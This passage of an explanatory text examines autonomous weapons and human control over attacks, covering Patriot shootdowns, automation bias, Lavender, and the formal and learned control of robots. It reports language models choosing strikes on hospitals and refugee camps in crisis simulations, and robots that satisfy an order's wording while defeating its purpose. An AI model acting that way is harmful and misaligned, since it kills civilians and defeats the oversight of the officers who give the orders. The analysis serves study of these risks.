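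The article argues that the person who launches the drone directs it at the command centre, just as he would direct the bomb, though a critic might say that the drone singles out civilians while the bomb kills them incidentally. The drone isn't an agent that makes its own choices, so its predictable errors count as part of the expected civilian harm. If the drone kills fewer people than the bomb, the duty to minimise harm requires the attacker to use it.

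If the numbers are right and these are the only two weapons, the bomb is hard to defend, since it kills the same cleaners and secretaries as well as other people. The argument depends on someone being able to predict that the software will make three to five mistakes. An engineer could estimate how often it confuses mops with rifles by testing it in many offices. Errors that nobody has thought of are much harder to estimate, and a system without common sense is especially likely to make them.

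### Failures outside the laboratory

Paul Scharre describes one such failure in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had developed a system to detect people for its Squad X programme, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The developers spent six days training it with a team of Marines. Business Insider reports that the Marines then devised a game in which eight of them put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

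A DARPA robot failed to detect any of the Marines who disguised themselves or moved in unusual ways, according to Inquirer's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another walked along disguised as a fir tree, with his smile still visible. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that the robot's developers had trained it to detect people walking.

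A human guard would have stopped a giggling box even without training for one. But the evidence here is a single informal game, which someone identified only as Phil described to Scharre. The account includes no comparison with human guards and no results for people walking normally. The game still shows a failure that could endanger civilians, because a weapon that counts the people near a target before it fires might miss a family crawling under fire or carrying mattresses over their heads.

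In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition program that had learned to find a missile from one angle. When given images from another angle, it was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while the Maven software was right about 60 percent of the time, and only around 30 percent in snow.

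These are historical results, and current software may well do better. The figures also don't measure false alarms, such as how often the software would have mistaken a tractor for a tank. Simpson's example is still useful because the software's confidence stayed high when its accuracy collapsed. A certainty threshold of 80 percent would have let nearly all of those errors through.

Tanks are easier to identify than people, and some targets are easier still. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that no civilian ships look much like warships, and that an incoming missile is always hostile. The article also says that an anti-tank weapon may hit heavy construction vehicles. Before launch, a commander who knows that a road crew is working nearby can supply the common sense the weapon lacks and keep it away.

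### Language models and the law of war

Large language models, like those behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of text, including text about human behavior and the laws of war. They can explain why children play with toy guns, and models that also process images can often describe such a scene from a clear photograph. These abilities are much closer to common sense than anything available when Sharkey wrote. Two recent tests examined how such models handle military rules.

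*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions for testing AI models, based on US texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from particular passages, and people checked them. Each question has three possible answers. In one, an attack on an important target will probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer describes proportionality and precautions, and the wrong ones are that any civilian harm makes the attack unlawful and that civilian deaths don't matter.

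The researchers say they tested 21 models, though the results table lists 20. Average scores ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Models rarely refused to answer; the highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent. They did worse on questions that required weighing values or resolving an ambiguity than on questions that required picking out a stated fact.

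Some questions are easy because the wrong answers are extreme. Others, such as one about checking a senior officer's financial disclosure, have little to do with protecting civilians. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3 percent, slightly below the older GPT-4o, so the test may not separate good models well. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out uncertain sensor data and deception, and that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

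*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which actions models choose in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played six countries over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The study ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, ten in each of three regions.

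| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The choices also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each kind of strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The average estimate rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

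These rates don't predict how a model would behave in a real command post. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human group for comparison. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 countries × 14 turns × 3), so even LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian target in only slightly more than 1 percent of them. But striking a hospital is an unacceptable error however rarely it happens, and the models were choosing from a list that named the target.

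GPT-4o took part in both tests. It answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly and still attacked civilian targets in a third of its simulations. The tasks differ too much to subtract one score from the other, but they suggest that a model can know a rule and not act on it. Neither test required a model to recognise anything:

| Task | What the model receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
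| *ARMOR 2025* | A written case and three answers | Pick the answer that matches the rule |
| Drinkall's simulation | A list of named targets and a summary of events | Choose actions, with no need to identify the target |
| Drone patrol | Images and other sensor data | Work out who is there and what they are doing, then apply the rule |

Most of the patrol drone's difficulty is in identifying who is there. If it identified people correctly in 80 percent of cases and then applied the right rule 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right in 76 percent of cases. Better legal knowledge could raise that to 80 percent at most.

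Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may make fewer of these mistakes. But the tests gave models written descriptions, and in the field they would have to interpret a few blurred pixels. A model that recognises a toy gun in a sharp photograph has some of the necessary knowledge, but a drone's footage at night may not show enough detail for the model to use that knowledge.

### When a soldier's intuition deserves trust

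Sharkey quotes an experienced US Air Force pilot, Colonel David Sullivan, who asked how engineers would build software with a "gut instinct or sixth sense". Soldiers do sometimes sense danger before they can explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such judgements deserve trust. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement and Klein for admiring studies of experts, but they largely agreed.

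Klein studied firefighters, including a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the living room was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He knew from experience what a kitchen fire is like, so he noticed that this one was different.

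Kahneman and Klein concluded that such intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

A soldier who has patrolled one market for months has seen it on quiet days and before attacks, so he may notice that the tea seller has closed early and the children have gone. A soldier who arrived last week has the same training and probably the same confidence, but he hasn't learned what is normal there. He may miss these signs or mistake a local custom for a threat.

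People who attack from a distance often get poor feedback. If a crew fires at a man who seemed to be planting a bomb and nobody visits the site, the crew may never learn that he was repairing a water pipe. After a hundred such strikes, the crew may feel more certain but won't necessarily be better at recognising bombers. Crews' intuition could improve if the army investigated its strikes and told them what they had hit.

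Human emotion can endanger civilians or protect them. Arkin argues that fear may make a soldier shoot at a car that fails to stop. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, describes a soldier who faces a child with a real gun, thinks of his own children and looks for a way to capture the child, even though the law might allow him to shoot.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions also apply to software that learns from examples, which needs regular cues and correct feedback. Engineers can provide both for warships at sea, using thousands of pictures whose labels they can check. Both are harder to get in a guerrilla war, where fighters change their habits to avoid detection and investigators often can't establish who the dead were. A person with good local knowledge may still notice something odd about the scene and wait. A machine can wait too, but only if its designers have found a way for it to detect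 that the scene is unlike its training data.

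## Human approval and supervision of attacks

A person can supply the common sense that a weapon's software lacks, for example by recognising that an apparently armed figure on the road is a child with a toy. This works only if the person has the right information, enough time to think about it and a way to change what the weapon does.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

Engineers call control "in-the-loop" when a person makes most of the decisions, and "on-the-loop" or supervisory when the machine runs by itself and a person can intervene. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) illustrates the difference with Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops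 it.

A commander can also set limits on area, time and targets before launch and then leave the weapon alone. For the patrol drone, these ways of working compare as follows:

| Form of supervision | What the person must know | How long the person has | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | What this target is, who is near it and what destroying it would achieve | Until the target escapes or attacks someone | The target, weapon and timing, or whether to attack at all |
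| Supervising with a veto | What the drone is about to attack, and why that is wrong | Seconds, or slightly longer if the missile accepts orders in flight | Usually only whether the attack goes ahead |
| Setting limits beforehand | Which targets and civilians the drone may meet over the whole area and period | Hours or days | Every limit before launch, but no particular strike afterwards |

Approval and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the drone proposes 100 attacks, five of which would hit civilians by mistake, and the officer judges perfectly but responds too late one time in ten. If the drone needs approval, the army loses an average of 9.5 lawful attacks and harms no civilians. If the drone attacks unless the officer vetoes, the army loses no lawful attacks, but an average of 0.5 mistaken attacks go ahead. Approval is therefore safer for civilians, but militaries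 have a reason to prefer the veto when targets move fast.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The victims were military, but a system that misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile could also misclassify an airliner.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and the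 navigator.

The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The classification criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode.
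- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators blamed the failed identification equipment and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British and American findings can both be true, because the British board also faulted the rules.

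After this, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order set off a launch. The Patriot missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

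Hawley attributes the safeguard's failure to an officer who did not know or had forgotten what his order would do, but Central Command attributed it to a mistake that several people shared. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Their reports seemed to confirm one another, which made them all more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

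### Training operators to trust the machine

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in that campaign, nine times at ballistic missiles and twice at allied aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements hit their own side. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, an extreme case of the base-rate problem.

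The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also recorded a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Leaving the decision to people would therefore not have removed the risk of friendly fire.

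Hawley traces the operators' trust to decisions that other people made years earlier. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

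Even good training may not be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have had little to do are slower to notice a fault and take longer to regain control. Hawley warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

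The Army later added false alarms to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He does not oppose automation, since operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed if dozens of missiles arrived at once.

One possible compromise is to vary the machine's authority during the mission. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* does this with a formula, whose weights in the worked example are:

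**Change in the machine's authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty**

With starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, the result is 0.18, so the machine gains authority. Later in the simulation, trust collapses and the machine abruptly loses its authority. The researchers chose these values, so the simulation isn't evidence of how people behave. But it illustrates a real problem, which is that such schemes return control to the operator when the situation is most confusing and the operator is most out of practice.

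### Experiments on advice from machines

The Patriot crews may have had little reason to doubt their computer. Experiments can distinguish justified trust from automation bias because researchers control how good the computer's advice is.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people identified enemy combatants and civilians in a deliberately uncertain visual task. A robot then gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement gave no information about the target. People nevertheless reversed most of the identifications it disputed, along with their decisions to kill, and performed much worse. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least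 humanlike one.

A calculation with invented figures shows why useless advice does harm. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70 percent of the time. The robot disputes half of the answers at random, and the person gives in to 60 percent of those objections:

**Final accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.58**

The person gives up 21 correct answers in every 100 and corrects only 9 wrong ones. If the person always gave in, the final accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

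Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with help from an adviser described as either a human or an AI, and as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how much people relied on it. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them trust it more than they should.

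People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, many participants questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as saving more lives. However, people don't always know what has influenced them, so their written explanations can't rule out automation bias. Someone might also reject a robot's opinion on whether a killing is justified but accept its claim that the man in the picture has a rifle.

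None of these experiments can show how often a soldier would wrongly accept advice to fire. The participants were in no danger and killed nobody, and members of the public lack a soldier's training. Real targeting software is also better than random, so accepting its advice will often be right. Combat might make people more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are tired and frightened. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues do show that advice can change a person's decision even when it has no value. The Patriot shootdowns are evidence of a similar effect under real conditions, although the operators' training, the software and faulty equipment also contributed.

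### Reports about Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Common Dreams says the reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it marked people for officers to consider. Abraham's report is about whether the officers' approval was a real check.

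According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said officers usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The source called this a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

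In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all of them, the list would have wrongly included about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the list in 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. But an officer who checked only that each target was male would miss almost all of the errors, because a man with a loose connection to a militant would pass.

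The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the computer's information is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denies using AI to identify terrorists, and says it reviews targets carefully before strikes and considers humanitarian factors when choosing weapons, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report.

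Some of these statements could be true together, since an officer who approves a recommendation after looking at it for 20 seconds has formally made the decision. But the sources' description is hard to reconcile with a careful review of every target. The sources are anonymous, and the military has an interest in denying their account. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle this. For example, if 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong and officers rejected only 1 percent, they missed at least nine out of ten errors.

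### Checking a thousand targets a day

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a US congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses argued that a person's approval of an AI-enabled decision may not amount to control if that person lacks the time or information to check it.

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Retired general Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define the word.

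A military can check a thousand targets a day without rushing if it has enough people. At half an hour per target, the checks would take 500 hours, which 63 people could complete in an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one person could do them all in less than six hours. The number of targets is therefore little evidence of the quality of the checks unless the military also says how many people did them and what they examined. The witnesses' warning is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how long American officers spend on each target.

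The lawyer Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that people under time pressure tend to act on a recommendation instead of holding back. She fears that mass production of targets could reduce the human role to pressing a button. More time would help, but only if the reviewer can check evidence other than the computer's. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab listed it as a military facility, so an officer could have spent an hour rereading the entry without finding the error.

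### Moving judgement earlier

Larry Lewis of CNA argued in 2018 that diplomats focused too much on the person who pulls the trigger. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, even though people made the final decisions. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew aimed at a convoy of women and children because it expected an attack.

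Lewis proposes doing more to assess the risks to civilians before anyone has to make a decision under pressure. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave these risks more weight when it planned operations. One method was to record the "pattern of life", meaning what civilians in an area normally do. If analysts have watched a field for a week, they may know that girls cut grass there every morning, so a patrol is less likely to mistake a sickle for a rifle.

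The available data suggest that these changes reduced civilian casualties without making operations less effective. This evidence from a real war is encouraging, but it compares one period with another. The force changed several practices, and the fighting may have changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of earlier planning. The evidence also concerns human crews. A soldier who has learned the local routine can use that knowledge in situations the briefing didn't cover, but an autonomous weapon can use only what its software can represent.

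The Patriot shootdowns support Lewis's argument. Before the Patriot crew's one minute to decide began, other people had chosen the broad classification criteria, designed the training, planned the Tornado's route and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. Correcting any of these might have saved the Tornado's crew without requiring anyone to think faster.

Earlier judgement can't replace the power to intervene later, because a pattern of life won't show that the school bus is running 20 minutes late today. Lewis recommends human control over the whole targeting process and suggests starting with uses where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater operations and air defence. For the drone, this would mean studying the road first, setting tight limits and still having an officer approve each attack.

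### Civilians killed by piloted drones in Ukraine

Many of the short-range drones used in Ukraine have a human pilot who watches live video and can steer the drone into a single vehicle or person. These drones have still killed many civilians. The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported that short-range drones killed nearly 400 civilians and injured more than 2,600 between February 2022 and April 2025.

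These figures show that a human pilot and a precise weapon do not guarantee civilians' safety. They can't show whether autonomous drones would do better or worse, because they don't include how many attacks the pilots made or how many civilians the pilots recognised and spared. They also count mistakes and deliberate attacks together. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

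A sharper picture, a second observer or another minute to look might stop a pilot who mistakes a farmer's van for an army vehicle. But if the pilot knows the driver is a farmer and wants to kill him, a sharper picture makes the attack easier. An approving officer could prevent the attack, unless that officer ordered it. A software rule against attacking civilians would help only if the attackers could not switch it off.

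The reports about Lavender describe something between these cases. A commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and approves them all without checking may not want to kill any particular civilian, but can expect civilians to die. Better recognition software would not correct the decision to skip the checks.

Investigators therefore need to establish what the attacker knew, as well as what the weapon hit. A drone's video may help, for example if it shows the pilot following a cyclist in plain view for several minutes, or returning to strike the people who came to help. If software proposed the attack, investigators would also need the recommendation, the evidence shown on the officer's screen, and a record of how long the officer took to approve the attack.

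## Turning an order into robot action

An officer who sets a limit or calls off an attack relies on the machine to understand the order and carry it out. Much of the research on this problem uses unarmed robots, whose mistakes do less harm.

### One order in five steps

Suppose soldiers send a wheeled robot with a camera on an arm into a damaged building to look for trapped people. A clinic on the ground floor is still treating patients, so their officer tells the robot, "Search the building but stay out of the clinic."

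The software first has to interpret the order as a set of goals and limits. The order doesn't specify what to search for or whether "the clinic" includes the waiting room. If the software applies the limit only to the treatment rooms, the robot will drive in among the people waiting.

Grounding then links the words to particular rooms. If the clinic has moved since the robot's map was made, the robot will avoid the old rooms and enter the clinic. Newer systems can also ground words in a camera image. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes Google DeepMind models that find a named object in an image and mark its position. This works better for a mug on a table than for a clinic, which from the corridor may look like an ordinary door with a handwritten sign.

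The planner chooses the order of the rooms and the route between them. The shortest route to the storeroom may run through the clinic, so the planner has to apply the limit to the route as well as to the rooms the robot searches.

Before the robot moves, a separate check can compare its plan with the limits. The check would catch a route through the clinic, but if it uses the same outdated map as the planner, it will miss any mistakes the map caused.

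Finally, the motors carry out the plan, and wheels can slip or the arm can swing through an open door. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows how large the gap between planning and execution can be. It includes ten attempts by general-purpose AI models to plug in a simulated charger, all of which failed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon turned the plug to within 4 degrees of the right angle but left it almost 16 centimetres from its target position. The task allowed an error of half a centimetre.

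The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar division of labour as the dominant design, in which a language model plans and conventional controllers carry out each movement within safety limits. It recommends checking the robot's situation before each action and asking questions when the goal is unclear, since a misunderstanding can cause physical harm.

A robot can also complete all five steps and still defeat the purpose of the order. It might drive in and out of each room without turning its camera, which counts as a visit but finds nobody. It might park in the clinic's doorway, technically outside the clinic but blocking the stretchers. Or it might keep its wheels in the corridor and reach its arm through a hatch to film the patients. Preventing each of these would require another rule, as with Briggs's towers of soda cans.

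### Writing the order as a formula

One way to remove the ambiguity is to write the order in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell University, helped to develop a method that turns such statements into robot controllers. If the building has an office, a workshop and a storeroom besides the clinic, the order becomes:

**♦office ∧ ♦workshop ∧ ♦storeroom ∧ □¬clinic**

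| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| office, workshop, storeroom, clinic | True whenever the robot is in that room |
| ♦ | At some moment, now or later |
| □ | At every moment |
| ¬ | Not |
| ∧ | And |

So the robot must visit the office, the workshop and the storeroom at least once each, and must never be in the clinic. Both kinds of statement are necessary, because a robot that never left the entrance would satisfy □¬clinic without visiting any of the three rooms.

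*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses a restricted form of this logic that computers can handle faster. Each goal is a condition that must be met again and again. For example, □♦(office ∨ person), where ∨ means "or", makes the robot keep coming back to the office unless its sensor has detected a person. The symbol ○ refers to the next step, so □(○person ⇒ ○camera) means that whenever the sensor detects a person in the next step, the camera must be on in that step.

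An algorithm then treats the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings move first by changing what the sensors detect, and the robot responds. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions, the algorithm turns that strategy into a controller. The calculation time grows with the cube of the number of possible situations. Each extra yes-or-no sensor can double that number and so make the calculation take eight times as long.

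If no winning strategy exists, the algorithm produces no controller. For example, if the only door to the storeroom is inside the clinic, the officer learns that the order is impossible before the robot moves, and can drop the storeroom from the order or ask the clinic for permission to enter. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) covers how to find a minimal explanation of why such an order can't work, which is useful when there are dozens of rules.

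The algorithm can also expose conflicts that people miss. In a simulated test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places. One rule required it to start herding any dog it sensed, and another to start herding any cat unless it was already herding a mouse. A third rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. The algorithm could not build a controller, because the rules contradicted each other if a dog and a cat appeared at once. The researchers fixed this by giving dogs priority.

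### What the proof guarantees

The full formula has the form "assumptions ⇒ behaviour". It means that if the surroundings behave as the engineers assumed, the robot will do what the order requires. If an assumption is false, the formula is true whatever the robot does, so the proof no longer guarantees that the robot will follow the order.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the environment is fully known, the sensors always give the true state of the world, and the motor controllers can take the robot from one room to the next without passing through a third. Under these conditions, the robot will never enter the clinic, however people move around it.

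Some broken assumptions are easy to notice. If somebody carries the robot into another room, the controller will probably have no valid next move, and the robot will stop. But if the clinic has moved since someone drew the map, every reading will look normal, and the robot will drive in among the patients even though its controller is working exactly as the proof describes.

The proof also covers only what the symbols represent. "Office" is true when the robot's position is inside the office, so the quick visit without looking around counts as a search, and an arm reaching into the clinic doesn't count as entering it. Engineers can add symbols for a completed camera sweep or the arm's position, but this makes the calculation larger. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off in which a more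 realistic model of the robot and its surroundings makes the calculation harder and affects what kind of guarantee engineers can obtain.

Translating the order from English is another weak point, because a proof about the wrong formula doesn't protect anyone. *GinSign* (2025) addresses one part of the translation, linking ordinary words to the symbols in a particular robot's formulas. The officer could also check the result on a map that shows the forbidden rooms in red. An officer who knows where a clinic is would then see if it was marked in the wrong wing.

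### Models that turn pictures and words into movements

A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and an instruction and produces movements directly, without needing a formula. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the approach took off in July 2023 with Google's RT-2. When researchers told an RT-2 robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can towards her photograph. She appeared nowhere in its robot training data, but the model had learned about her from the internet.

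These models work in a short loop:

1. Software converts the picture and the instruction into tokens, the small units of data that language models process.
2. The model calculates which movement is likely to come next, based on recordings of robots doing similar tasks.
3. The robot carries out that movement, or a short series of movements.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

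No part of this loop corresponds to the formula □¬clinic. The words "stay out of the clinic" affect the robot's movements only to the extent that training has linked such words to avoiding such places.

In *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, Ralls reports a 2026 comparison of how well different models followed instructions on a real robot arm. When the instruction fixed the colour order for stacking four cubes, π0.5, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, succeeded 64.0 percent of the time. Dynin-Robotics, from Seoul National University, succeeded 68.5 percent of the time, and NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy 42.0 percent. Yet Cosmos Policy was the best of the group at stacking the cubes in any order, so it could handle the cubes but was much worse at keeping to a restriction in the instruction. An order such as "stay out of the clinic" also requires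 a robot to keep to a restriction.

Other tests in 2026 used tasks that the robots had not been specifically trained to do. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported that its WALL-OSS-1.0 model completed 55.1 percent of 312 tasks on real robots, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). The American company LiberAI (2026) reported that its Liber-0 model succeeded in 36.0 percent of 600 trials, which covered 60 tasks proposed by GPT-6. Its success rate was 63.5 percent for picking something up and putting it down, 34.0 percent for other handling tasks, and only 10.5 percent for the hardest group, which included long tasks.

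Both companies tested their own products on different tasks, so the two totals are weak evidence of which model is better. The drop on hard tasks is more informative. If a robot completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 15-step task only 46 percent of the time. Searching five rooms, at three steps per room, would already take 15 steps.

Small differences between models may also be due to chance. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90 percent of 70 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate from 80.5 to 95.9 percent.

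Many newer systems therefore use separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one such system, which Google DeepMind announced in July. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. Because the models are separate, engineers can check each step before the robot takes it, and the planner can ask a question.

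### Knowing when to ask

A robot that never asks for clarification will act on bad guesses, but asking about everything would make it useless. Language models make it harder to decide when to ask because they often express high confidence in wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses practice cases to determine how much confidence a robot needs to act without asking.

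The language model first lists up to four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score. The engineers have already collected practice cases in which they know the correct action, and they use the scores of those correct actions to set a threshold:

**Threshold = the kth highest score, where k = (number of cases + 1) × target rate, rounded up**

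Suppose that in nine practice cases, the model gave the correct actions scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. For a target rate of 80 percent, k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so the threshold is the eighth highest score, 0.30. If a new case resembles these nine, the score of its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. In eight of those ten positions, it is at least 0.30.

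The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks. For a target of 90 percent, k is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.12, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. With invented scores, the search of the building might go like this:

| Door | Score for "search it" | Score for "skip it" | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
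| Storeroom | 0.93 | 0.04 | Searches | Searches |
| Office with a medical poster | 0.70 | 0.22 | Searches | Asks |
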